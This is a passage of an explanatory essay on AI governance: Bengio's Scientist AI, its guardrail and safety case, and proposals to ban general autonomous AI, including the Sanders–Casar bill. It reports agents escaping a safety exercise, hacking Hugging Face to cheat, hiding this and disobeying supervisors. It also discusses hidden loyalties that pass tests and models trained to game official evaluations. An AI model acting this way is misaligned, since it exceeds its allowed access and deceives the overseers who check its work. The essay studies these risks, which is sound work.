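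Having the AI obey the law would not have settled the Pentagon dispute either. Amodei worried that existing law might permit too much surveillance. An AI that followed the law perfectly would help with everything legislators had failed to prohibit, and a ruler with a compliant legislature could change the law first. If developers want a system to refuse some lawful orders too, somebody has to choose which ones.

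At present, that is mostly the supplier. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) objects to a company keeping control over lawful military uses of technology that the military depends on. One can share this objection without agreeing with the Pentagon about Anthropic. No voter chose Amodei, and another company could use the same training methods to protect its own interests. The Pentagon tests each new model, but a well-hidden loyalty is designed to pass tests. Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had tried anything like this. Still, people who welcome a supplier's veto when it blocks surveillance may not trust every other supplier with one.

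Buying from several companies would limit what any one of them could do, but it would also make each company's refusal easier to ignore, as the OpenAI deal showed. Congress could set limits that bind the Pentagon whichever model it buys, for instance by requiring a warrant before the Pentagon uses AI to analyze purchased data about Americans. Such a law would take the decision away from both Hegseth and Amodei. Enforcing it would still require people inside the military who could see what the AI was doing and were free to report a breach.

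## Scientist AI and the use of a non-agentic period

Most people who hope for a safer period of automation expect it to end, so its value depends on how well people use it, above all to learn how to build adaptable agents that people can trust. AI with mostly crystallized intelligence might be too limited to help much with this new research. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist who helped develop deep learning, instead wants to build intelligent AI without agency.

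In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) propose a design called Scientist AI. They argue that an AI system needs intelligence, goals of its own and "affordances", or ways of acting on the world, to escape human control. A robotaxi has goals and affordances but little intelligence outside driving. Scientist AI would have as much intelligence as its makers could give it, no goals, and a single affordance, stating how probable something is. It could work out how an unprecedented flood would affect traffic but would not drive a car.

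### How it would work

Scientist AI has two parts. A world model writes theories that could explain the data, in terms of causes and effects. An inference component then answers questions by averaging the theories' predictions. Each theory counts in proportion to

2^(−length in bits) × P(data if the theory is true)

so a theory loses half its weight for every extra bit needed to write it down, and gains weight by fitting the data. Suppose two theories describe how a new drug works (the numbers are invented):

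| | Theory A | Theory B |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 20 bits | 22 bits |
| Probability of the data if the theory is true | 10% | 40% |
| Final weight | 50% | 50% |
| Predicted chance of liver damage | 1% | 40% |

Theory B fits the data four times as well as theory A, but its two extra bits of complexity cancel that advantage, so the two theories are equally probable. Scientist AI would therefore report the average of their risk estimates, 20.5%. Ordinary training might produce a model that settles on theory A alone and reports 1%, because nothing in that training rewards considering both theories.

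No computer could list every possible theory, so neural networks would approximate both steps. Bengio and colleagues concede that researchers have tried the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields, with networks much smaller than today's leading models.

The training data also needs preparation, because most text is evidence that somebody said something, which may be false. LawZero, the Montreal non-profit that Bengio founded to build Scientist AI, plans to label most statements as claims and reserve another format for facts such as proofs and measurements. In an interview for 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that gives career advice, Bengio used the example of people who say that the Earth is flat. To explain why they say so, the system would have to estimate whether the Earth is flat, and it would find that a false belief explains the evidence better than a flat Earth does.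 Because the two formats stay separate, a user could later ask what is true instead of what a person would say.

Predictions can also come true because somebody makes them. If a trusted AI predicts that a bank will probably fail, customers withdraw their money and the bank fails. If the AI predicts that the bank is sound, the bank survives. Either forecast would be accurate, so a system with a hidden goal could choose the one that served that goal. One remedy is to ask the AI what would happen if nobody saw the forecast. Another is to have separate, inspectable software choose between the accurate answers by a published rule, such as preferring the less harmful one.

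### A research aid and a guardrail

Bengio and colleagues propose three uses for the system. One is as a research aid that would suggest theories and then the experiments that best distinguish between them. If two theories are equally likely, an experiment for which they predict opposite results shows which is right and provides one bit of information, while an experiment for which they predict the same result provides none. People would carry out the experiments, so the AI wouldn't need its own laboratory.

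As a guardrail, Scientist AI would check another AI's proposed actions. It would consider the plausible readings of a safety rule, estimate the chance that an action violates at least one of them, and block the action if that chance was too high. It could also help determine whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent, and if so how. Bengio and colleagues consider it risky to ask existing agents this question, because they might propose designs with back doors that people could not detect.

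LawZero has so far published more theory than results. It started in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropists. According to Be Giant's promotional article *How to keep AI in check?* (2026), LawZero plans to demonstrate its first working products in 2027, beginning with the guardrail. In July, LawZero (2026) announced that Nvidia had donated computing power to train and evaluate core components. In September, LawZero (2026) said that Canada and Germany would provide up to C$300 million. The papers LawZero lists include an experiment in which existing language models could often detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity.

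### The safety case

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed argument for the design. Its central condition is that training must never reward the predictor for the effects of its answers. This even rules out choosing between two versions based on which made fewer errors after release, because that could favour a version whose answers made the world easier to predict.

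Training could still produce a dangerous predictor by accident. To bound this risk, the paper groups possible predictors by their training error and shows that

P(training yields a dangerous predictor) ≤ *C* × *R*

*R* is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any of these groups before training. *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply that share. The inequality is easy to prove if *C* is finite, so the argument depends on whether both numbers are small.

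Bengio and colleagues argue that *R* is tiny because serious harm would take many coordinated mistakes. They imagine a guardrail for a mental-health chatbot that has to misjudge 100 messages to each of 100 users. If one predictor in 100 makes any given mistake, and the mistakes are independent, the share that makes all 10,000 is

(1/100)^10,000 = 10^−20,000

The paper offers this only as an illustration, and its theorem does not assume independence. But the mistakes of a single model usually have common causes. If a predictor treated any message that sounded caring as trustworthy, this one error could produce all 10,000 mistakes, and *R* would be as large as the share of predictors with that error. The paper acknowledges that its estimate fails if harmful errors lie in directions that barely affect training error. It also says that nobody can compute *C* or *R* directly, and that tests could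 refute, but not prove, that *R* is small.

The guardrail compares each answer with giving no answer, which assumes that doing nothing is safe. But Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by doing nothing at dark intersections. Harm can also build up from answers that each pass the test, for example when coup plotters split their plan into ordinary requests. The guardrail may take earlier requests into account, but the paper leaves it to whoever deploys the system to show that the total risk stays acceptable.

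LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) limits its argument to hidden goals in the predictor. The argument does not cover deliberate misuse, isolated honest mistakes or the safety of agents built on top of the predictor. An honest predictor would still answer truthfully if a dictator asked which protest leaders to arrest.

### Loops, costs and rivals

Anyone with access to Scientist AI could turn it into an agent with a short program. The program lists possible actions, queries Scientist AI for the probability that each would achieve a goal, carries out the one most likely to succeed, and includes the result in the next query. This adds the execution step that Karnofsky's tool AI leaves out.

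Bengio and colleagues raised this objection themselves in 2025. They proposed having a second copy of Scientist AI screen questions and answers, protecting access to the system, and relying on laws for the rest. By 2026, Bengio had told 80,000 Hours that he had overemphasized the absence of agency and that, after the guardrail, he wanted to build an agent from the predictor. Ordinary software that people could inspect would surround the predictor and supply the agency, while the predictor stayed honest.

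However, an agent that searches for good plans will also find plans that its guardrail misjudges. Suppose the guardrail wrongly approves one harmful plan in 10,000. If the agent tries 50,000 harmful variants, the chance that at least one gets through is

1 − 0.9999^50,000 ≈ 99.3%

Bengio answers that the system would also estimate how far to trust each of its probabilities, and would reject questions it could not answer reliably. This would help if the guardrail marked its wrong estimates as unreliable. It would not stop plans that the guardrail confidently misjudged, and an intensive search would tend to find such plans. LawZero is still working on agents of this kind, and its published safety case does not cover them.

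The cost objection is partly about checking and partly about catching up. Checking looks affordable. In the earlier web agency example, an AI prepared each change for $0.30, and the time a person spent reviewing it cost $5. Even if Scientist AI needed ten times as much computing to check a change as the agent needed to make it, the check would cost $3, which is less than the human review.

Catching up is harder because, according to Bengio and colleagues, a guardrail must be at least as capable as the AI it guards, so LawZero has to keep pace with much larger companies. It also has to do so without rewarding the predictor for results in the world, although such rewards helped make commercial agents competent. Wiblin, who interviewed Bengio for 80,000 Hours, reports that critics worry Scientist AI may arrive too late to matter, because the leading models are advancing so fast and are so expensive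 to match.

Bengio replies that the approach can use the same raw data and most of the same techniques as current models, and mainly changes the training objective and how the data is presented. He also hopes it will need less data. AlphaGo Zero's training games were all generated from the rules of Go, which fit on a page. If the world model learned similarly compact rules for other subjects, it could generate examples to train the inference component. This is plausible for physics, but few people would expect such compact rules to exist for office politics.

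In the meantime, LawZero could adapt an existing language model into a guardrail. That would be much cheaper, but the model would already have been trained to imitate people, which is one of the sources of hidden goals that the full design avoids.

Other developers may not wait, given the commercial pressure to build agents. Bengio and colleagues agree that technology alone cannot solve the problem and call for regulation and treaties. They argue that countries would agree on limits more easily if they could get most of AI's benefits without general agents. They also plan to have something useful ready at all times, in case AI advances suddenly before their long-term project is finished. The guardrail is the most realistic part of the plan because companies could adopt it without giving up their agents, but that would make agents somewhat safer without creating a non-agentic period.

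### Safety research by machine

If such a period did occur, people could use it for more than making better predictors. Forethought's *AI Tools for Existential Security* (Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt, 2025) suggests three kinds of tool: those that help people understand what is happening, such as forecasting systems; those that help rivals negotiate and keep agreements; and those that address particular dangers, for instance by automating research on AI safety. It argues that developers can get a useful tool sooner by collecting data for it or paying for its computing. Even a few months might matter if they meant that a defence arrived before the threat instead of after it.

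The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *AI for AI safety* (2025), describes a "sweet spot" in which AI is good enough to improve safety greatly but cannot yet overpower the people using it. He would use such AI to make systems safe, measure their risks, and help people restrain development when necessary. Scientist AI could extend the sweet spot to higher levels of ability, because a system without goals might remain safe where an agent would not. With crystallized AI, the sweet spot exists only if practised skill is enough for useful research.

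Crystallized skill is probably enough for some research, such as work on reducing sycophancy, a model's habit of telling users what they want to hear. Developers can measure how often a model does this, so an AI system could propose many changes to the model's training and build on the ones that lower the score. This suits crystallized skill because the score shows whether each attempt has worked. A non-agentic system could suggest the changes, but people or separate software would have to run the experiments.

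Much safety research has no such score, so somebody has to judge which proposals are worth pursuing. Scoring philosophical arguments also takes judgment, and in METR's November tests, models still did worse at it than people, though the models were improving.

Poor judgment wastes much of the benefit of producing ideas quickly. Suppose an automated laboratory generates 100 proposals, of which ten are good, and a judge decides whether to accept each one. (All the numbers are invented.)

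| Judge is right about | Good proposals accepted | Bad proposals accepted | Share of accepted proposals that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% of proposals | 6 | 36 | 14% |
| 80% of proposals | 8 | 18 | 31% |

The weaker judge barely improves on the 10% expected from random choice. If machines judged this badly, the laboratory would still depend on human experts, who could not read proposals nearly as fast as machines wrote them.

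An honest predictor might be a better judge of which safety research is promising, but it would have few verified facts to learn from. Mathematics has many, while most of what anyone knows about promising safety research is opinion. The 2026 paper treats generalization from well-documented subjects to informal ones as an assumption that still needs testing.

### What would carry over

If a slowdown pushed companies towards designs that learn from fewer examples, even excellent safety research done in the meantime on today's language models might be of little use. In its 2025 approach to AI safety, for instance, Google DeepMind assumes that general capabilities will not make large, sudden jumps, so that experiments on one generation can prepare developers for the next.

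A delay could make such a jump larger. If computing power for research triples each year, as Kwa estimates, a new learning method that arrives three years later will have 27 times as much computing power available. The first agents to use it could also use the forecasting and planning tools that people had built in the meantime. A tool that raised machine planning to the human level could greatly help an agent with poor judgment, even if it added little to what people can already do.

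Some kinds of work depend much less than others on how AI learns:

| Work done during the interval | Would it still help with a faster-learning design? |
|---|---|
| Securing computers and limiting what AI systems can reach | Mostly, though a more capable system would find more flaws |
| Inspection, incident reporting and agreements between rivals | Mostly, if the rules cover more than large language models |
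| Forecasting and negotiation tools | Yes, since people could go on using the old tools |
| Tests for deception and other bad behaviour | Partly, but a system that learns on the job could change after passing |
| Monitoring a model's written reasoning | Only if the new design also reasons in words |
| Maps of what the parts of a particular network do | Hardly, though the techniques for making them might |
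| Training that reduces a known fault | Uncertain, and developers would have to test it again |

This favours work on security and institutions over detailed study of current models, even though automated researchers need clear scores and studying current models provides more of them.

Scientist AI's mathematics can apply to different kinds of network, but only if they are trained under its conditions. An AI employee that learned a trade by noticing which of its decisions worked would break the main condition. LawZero's predictor could use records of such outcomes only in a later training run. It would stay fixed between training runs, like Drexler's services, though it would be much better at reasoning about new problems. The safety case therefore excludes learning on the job, which companies have good reason to want.

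LawZero might also contribute to the jump. If its world model learned from much less data, other developers could copy the technique and combine it with outcome-based rewards, which Bengio wants to avoid. Publishing the safety argument but withholding the most efficient training methods would reduce this risk, but make the work harder for outsiders to check.

The best reply to the carry-over objection is that the process of automated research could carry over even if its findings did not. Researchers with agents that could test thousands of remedies on a language model could use the same agents on its successor, and might learn in weeks what once took years. They would need access to the new system before anyone depended on it, reliable measures of its faults, and enough good judges to choose among the results. If the design first appeared inside a company that immediately used it to speed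 up its own research, outsiders might not be able to study it until it had helped build the next system.

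## Laws that would allow tools and ban general autonomous AI

Bengio and colleagues concede that a safer design will not stop other companies from building agents, and they want laws that would. Such a law has to define what it forbids clearly enough for a court to apply it. It also has to leave people free to use the translators, robotaxis and coding assistants that make automation worth having.

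### Aguirre's three properties

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, argues in his 2025 essay "Keep the Future Human" that the danger comes from combining high autonomy, generality and intelligence. AlphaGo was intelligent but narrow, a robotaxi is autonomous but narrow, and the first ChatGPT was general but did little by itself. Aguirre thinks people can keep control of systems like these. A system with all three could replace people outright, and he wants governments to prevent such systems until somebody can show that they are safe.

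His line differs from the one the case for crystallized AI implies. His sense of "intelligence" includes practised skill, so an agent trained on hundreds of occupations could have all three properties and still cope badly with anything new. Someone who fears only fluid intelligence would allow that agent.

Aguirre proposes rules that get stricter as a system gains more of the properties:

| The system is strong in | Before training | Before deployment |
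|---|---|---|
| None of the three | No requirement | No requirement |
| One | No requirement | Depends on the risk and the use |
| Two | Registration with the government | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| All three | Government approval of a safety plan | A much stricter safety case, including a shutdown switch that nobody can remove |

He would also ban any system that takes more than 10^27 operations to train or runs at more than 10^20 operations per second, until countries agree to raise these caps. At the maximum speed, a training run would reach the training cap in 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days. The speed cap matters because a finished model can become more capable by thinking for longer or running as many copies.

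For systems with all three properties, Aguirre also wants strict liability, under which a victim need not prove carelessness, and joint liability, under which the victim can recover the full loss from any company involved. The victim would not have to show whether the model's developer or the firm that gave it tools was at fault. Full liability would correct the incentive in the earlier web agency example, where the agency dropped human approval too early because its customers bore half the cost of its mistakes.

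Liability is much weaker against catastrophes. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1-in-1,000 risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but the company can't lose more than it has, so its own expected loss is only $10 million. This is a good reason to have caps as well.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. It would permanently ban superintelligence, which it defines as either any AI that thinks better than people in most domains or tasks, or any AI that could work out how to destroy humanity or strip it of power, and then do it (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*).

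The sponsors, Sanders and Casar, first proposed a broader ban. Their summary from early September, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, included systems that only match human performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks" and systems that somebody could easily modify to do so.

The bill also bans systems with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill lists six and that one is enough. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company. The list includes the capacity to:

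- "automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development
- circumvent restrictions to hack into computers
- help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceive humans
- modify its own functions

A separate pause would apply to advanced AI, defined as systems that take at least 10^25 operations to train. This threshold is one-hundredth of Aguirre's cap, and the training of Meta's Llama 3.1 exceeded it in 2024. The pause would begin immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, companies would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. They would also have to submit plans before development and get final approval before public release, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

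The pause therefore has no fixed end date. A president who disliked the department could leave its posts empty, but that would prolong the pause.

People who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies could face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty", which normally means that the government dissolves the company.

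The bill has not become law. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, described it as unlikely to pass a Republican-controlled Congress that had struggled to agree even on milder rules. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Casar has since named a narrower priority for the next Congress, a "skinny bill" against recursive self-improvement, which he thinks might attract some Republicans. His colleague Ro Khanna planned a bill to ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards exist, according to Stan (2026) in *'Civilizational extinction risk'*. British legislators also have a bill against superintelligence, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*.

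### Four systems under the bill

| System | Aguirre's properties | Is it superintelligence? | Does it have a precursor trait? | Is it over the 10^25 line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small translation model | At most one | No | Almost certainly not | No |
| Robotaxi | Autonomy, perhaps intelligence at driving | No | Probably not | Depends on the model it is built from |
| Coding agent on a leading model | All three | Uncertain | Yes, by the sponsors' own account | Almost certainly |
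| Model scoring near 100% on unfamiliar games | Two, or three with a suitable harness | Uncertain | Not because of the games | Almost certainly |

**The translation service.** A common rule of thumb puts the operations needed to train a language model at six times its number of parameters times the number of tokens it reads. A translator with a billion parameters that reads a trillion tokens needs

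6 × 10^9 × 10^12 = 6 × 10^21

which is less than a thousandth of the bill's limit. But many companies now translate with a general model, as Drexler acknowledged when he revised his account of AI services. If that model can also write AI research code or find ways into computers, the precursor ban applies to it even when its instructions are only to translate. Supplying the same translation could be legal or a crime depending on the model behind it.

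Neither the superintelligence definition nor the listed traits are meant to cover a robotaxi, which does one dangerous job without a driver. The main doubt is whether it modifies its own functions. Waymo's engineers test updates and send them to the cars, so the cars don't rewrite themselves. A car that adjusted its own driving after every trip might qualify on a literal reading, although it would be no closer to superintelligence.

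Whether the bill would ban coding agents depends on what it means to "automate" AI research. If automating any part of the process is enough, the bill would cover every capable coding agent and perhaps some much older software that tunes neural networks. If the whole process must be automated, today's agents may not qualify, since people still direct the research. The bill could still ban those agents for "greatly" accelerating research, but nobody knows whether a court would consider doubling the pace of research enough.

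Other traits, such as hacking and deception, seem easier to establish. Sanders' announcement cited an incident in which more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped from a safety exercise and hacked the company Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment. According to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026), the agents tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors.

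The traits that the sponsors and the press have described do not include adapting to unfamiliar situations. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 would probably fall under the ban for their programming ability rather than for their near-perfect scores on the games in ARC-AGI-3. Whether they count as superintelligence depends on which people the law compares them with and how it counts "domains or tasks". Astra would do well if the law counted small games, but perhaps badly if it counted jobs that take months to learn.

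A future model might learn unfamiliar tasks from very few examples and take fewer than 10^25 operations to train. Unless it showed one of the listed traits, it could be legal until it outperformed people in most domains. In that case, the bill would have banned much crystallized skill while allowing the kind of learning that advocates of crystallized AI fear most.

### Would it outlaw AI already in use?

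Critics of the bill say it would ban today's models, and Reason has good evidence from the sponsors. In their September press release, the sponsors said that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can circumvent restrictions to hack into computers. The bill lists both traits, and its ban covers possession, so a company could not comply just by not training new models.

The criminal penalties also cover reckless violations. In criminal law, people are usually reckless if they know of a serious risk and take it anyway. Developers often can't tell what a model will be able to do until it has finished training, so a prison term for guessing wrong seems harsh. But some companies know a great deal. Anthropic, for example, told investors in November that it had met its own threshold for AI-accelerated research, so it would have trouble claiming to be surprised.

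The wording could also cover harmless programs, such as poker software, which deceives people whenever it bluffs. A court might exempt it because bluffing at cards could hardly lead to superintelligence, but a programmer who faces 20 years in prison would want to know in advance whether the law applies.

ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank, warned that a ban would sacrifice medical breakthroughs, scientific progress and lower costs for families. Casar replies that the bill would not pause all AI, and he has expressed excitement about medical breakthroughs. His answer holds for specialised medical models, many of which fall far below the 10^25 line, but not for a hospital that uses a leading general model.

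The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has a better defence of the vague definition. According to Resistbot's petition *Support the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, he argues that laws often regulate categories whose boundaries need expert interpretation, and that proof of superintelligence may come too late. This is persuasive for a licensing system, in which a company can ask the department before it acts, but less so for a ban that takes effect before the department has any experts.

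Some AI company employees support the bill even though it would hurt their employers. Cappelletti quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who thinks superintelligence could go extremely right or extremely wrong and that "we shouldn't be playing such games." Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for taking the danger seriously but preferred "a more measured approach."

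A milder approach is the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a 2025 Senate bill that would set up a federal programme to test advanced AI. According to Legisletter's *S. 2938*, the programme would have to examine AI that can work alone for long stretches, thinks at least as well as people in most fields, and might alter itself to escape control. This is close to Aguirre's combination of properties. A government could use such tests to find out where a legal line would fall before it imposed prison sentences for crossing it.

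### Enforcement and China

Large training runs are hard to hide. If a chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^25 operations would take 10,000 chips about 29 days. Few companies own that many chips, and inspectors could check their data centres and electricity use.

Finished models are much easier to hide because they are only files. Anyone in the United States who had downloaded a capable Chinese model might be breaking the ban on possession, and the government would have little chance of finding every copy. Even the limit on training would weaken as methods improved. If training an equally capable model took a third as many operations each year, a model that now takes 10^27 operations would take 10^25 in a little over four years.

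President Trump opposes what he calls a "globalist scheme to control" AI. He told the United Nations in September that "whoever wins superintelligence wins" and that the United States was well ahead of China. Some people in the technology industry also object to a mandatory American pause without an international agreement. If only American companies stopped, Chinese developers could use the time to catch up, and adaptable agents might come from a country outside American jurisdiction.

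Casar replied that letting companies make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry," Roll Call reports. That justifies binding rules but doesn't address what China would do. The bill deals with China by requiring the new department to work with the State Department to seek international agreements, and the sponsors' summary adds export controls. Sanders has urged Trump to negotiate limits with Xi Jinping.

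*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) includes draft text for a treaty that would postpone superintelligence until adequate safeguards exist, potentially for decades. Under such a treaty, a domestic ban would put the United States at much less of a disadvantage to other countries. Without one, the case for the bill depends on whether an American lead makes the outcome safer. Sanders thinks a lead does not make it safer if the leading companies admit that they are losing control of their own systems.

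### Training, deployment or both

A law that bans agents but allows tools has to define when a model becomes an agent. The same model can advise a person in one harness and act alone in another, and the harness may be a short program that a customer writes in an afternoon. The harness also affects how capable a model is, as the ARC-AGI-3 results showed, so an inspector who tested a model only in a bare harness could badly underestimate it.

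A rule about training avoids this problem by treating the model as dangerous regardless of how people use it. The rule takes effect early, when there is only one developer to inspect. But it also prevents safe uses, since the same model may run a company's agents and do its translations.

A rule about deployment could keep those uses. It might allow a leading model to answer questions but require a person's approval before it sends money or changes software. A company that runs the model on its own servers can see when a customer's program keeps calling it and feeding back results, and can refuse service. Nobody can do this for a model that customers run on their own computers. Approval can also become a formality, because someone who has to approve 600 actions an hour has six seconds for each and will soon click "yes" without reading.

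The sponsors' early phrase about systems that can "easily be modified" would close the gap between training and deployment by applying the law to what a model could become. But almost any strong chatbot can become an agent with little effort, so a ban on agents with this wording would effectively ban strong general models, and it might even cover Scientist AI.

Lists of traits are also easy to design around. The 1994 US assault weapons ban covered some guns by name and others by their features, and manufacturers then sold very similar guns without those features. An AI company could similarly train a model to refuse AI research in official tests, or sell the model and its harness through separate firms. Aguirre's joint liability would at least make selling through separate firms less attractive.

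Regulating both training and use seems more workable than regulating only one. The government could license large training runs, test each model in the best harness available, and then permit particular uses, with the strictest conditions on models that customers can download. This would preserve many services that run on general models, but the regulator would need to understand harnesses about as well as the companies do. The rules would also have to cover companies' internal use of unreleased models.

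Casar's skinny bill would focus on that internal use. If it worked, it could delay adaptable agents while leaving translators, robotaxis and most coding agents alone. But when asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the broader bill, which mentions recursive self-improvement only once and does not define it. If the new law banned only AI that builds its successor without human help, it would change little now, since Anthropic says Claude never works fully autonomously. If it banned AI from contributing to AI research at all, Anthropic would have to replace the system that writes more than 80% of its code. A useful limit would fall between these, perhaps on the share of research that AI may lead or on how fast a company's models may improve. To enforce it, regulators would depend on the kind of internal evidence that Anthropic removed from METR's public report.
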